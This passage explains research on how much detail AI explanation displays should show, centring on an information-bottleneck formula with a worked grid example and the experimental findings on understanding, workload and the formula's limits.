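Reading a display takes more effort when anything else competes for the operator's attention or when time is short, as in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment. People also differ in how well they direct their attention. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), a fuller display made decisions more accurate only for participants with better attentional control.

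### Understanding and detail as an equation

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, express the choice of how much to show in mathematical terms. They borrow the information bottleneck, a method for summarising data while keeping what helps to predict something of interest. The best summary is the one that maximises

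I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)

Here X is the full detail, Z is the summary and Y is what the person needs to predict. I stands for mutual information, the number of bits of information that one thing provides about another. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The first term measures how useful the summary is, and the second measures how much detail it contains. β sets how much each bit of detail counts against a summary, so a higher β leads to a simpler summary.

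Consider a robot on a grid of 16 squares that earns a point for entering any square in the top half and nothing in the bottom half. A coloured map could group the squares in various ways to show what the robot values. If every square is equally likely and β is 0.2, the scores are:

| Groups on the map | Detail in bits | Useful information in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All squares together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
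| Left and right halves | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Top and bottom halves | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Four quarters | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Every square separate | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |

The map with top and bottom halves works best. Showing all 16 squares separately adds three bits of detail that don't help, and dividing the grid into left and right gives the reader useless information to study.

Sanneman and colleagues tested whether people respond to the two quantities as the theory implies. In one experiment, participants saw maps of a 25-square grid with one to eight regions. Some maps grouped squares of similar value, and others used irrelevant groupings such as vertical strips. Participants ranked parts of the grid by importance, drew the most rewarding path and filled in a NASA-TLX. A second experiment used colours instead of locations. Each analysis included 45 people.

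The researchers measured how misleading a map was by its distortion, the average squared error in predicting a square's value from its region. Understanding fell sharply as distortion rose. On the grids, the correlation between distortion and participants' rankings was −0.83 when the values were scattered at random and −0.97 when they changed smoothly from square to square.

The link between detail and workload was weaker. The correlation was 0.53 on the random grid and a statistically non-significant 0.23 on the smooth one. The correlations for the two colour tasks, 0.24 and 0.18, were not significant either. The link became significant in each experiment when the researchers combined its two tasks and allowed for some people giving higher ratings than others.

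Better maps reliably helped people choose a path on the grids, but not in the colour experiment. The grid map covered the squares that participants had to cross, whereas the colour map was separate, so people had to translate it before they could use it. This suggests that information may be more useful when it is placed directly over the task, although lucky guessing may also have made the colour results less clear.

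The theory's account of workload is incomplete because it counts only the effort that detail in the explanation adds. Participants who saw a poor map had no other way to work out the robot's values, so a better map could not reduce that work, whereas the drone students could check the advice themselves. When Gegoff and colleagues added the software's workings to its scores, the display became more detailed but workload fell. A fuller equation would also include the effort of working out what the display leaves out.

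Even so, the formula could help designers choose between displays. Sanneman and colleagues suggest setting the highest acceptable workload, working out how much detail that allows, and then choosing the most informative explanation within that limit. A display in a busy cockpit would then show less detail than one in a quiet control room.

However, the designer has to know Y in advance. On the grid, Y was always the value of a square, but a power station operator may need to predict something that nobody thought of. A display that reduces a tank to "level normal" summarizes it efficiently for routine work, but omits the inlet valve's position, which could be the only sign of a leak.
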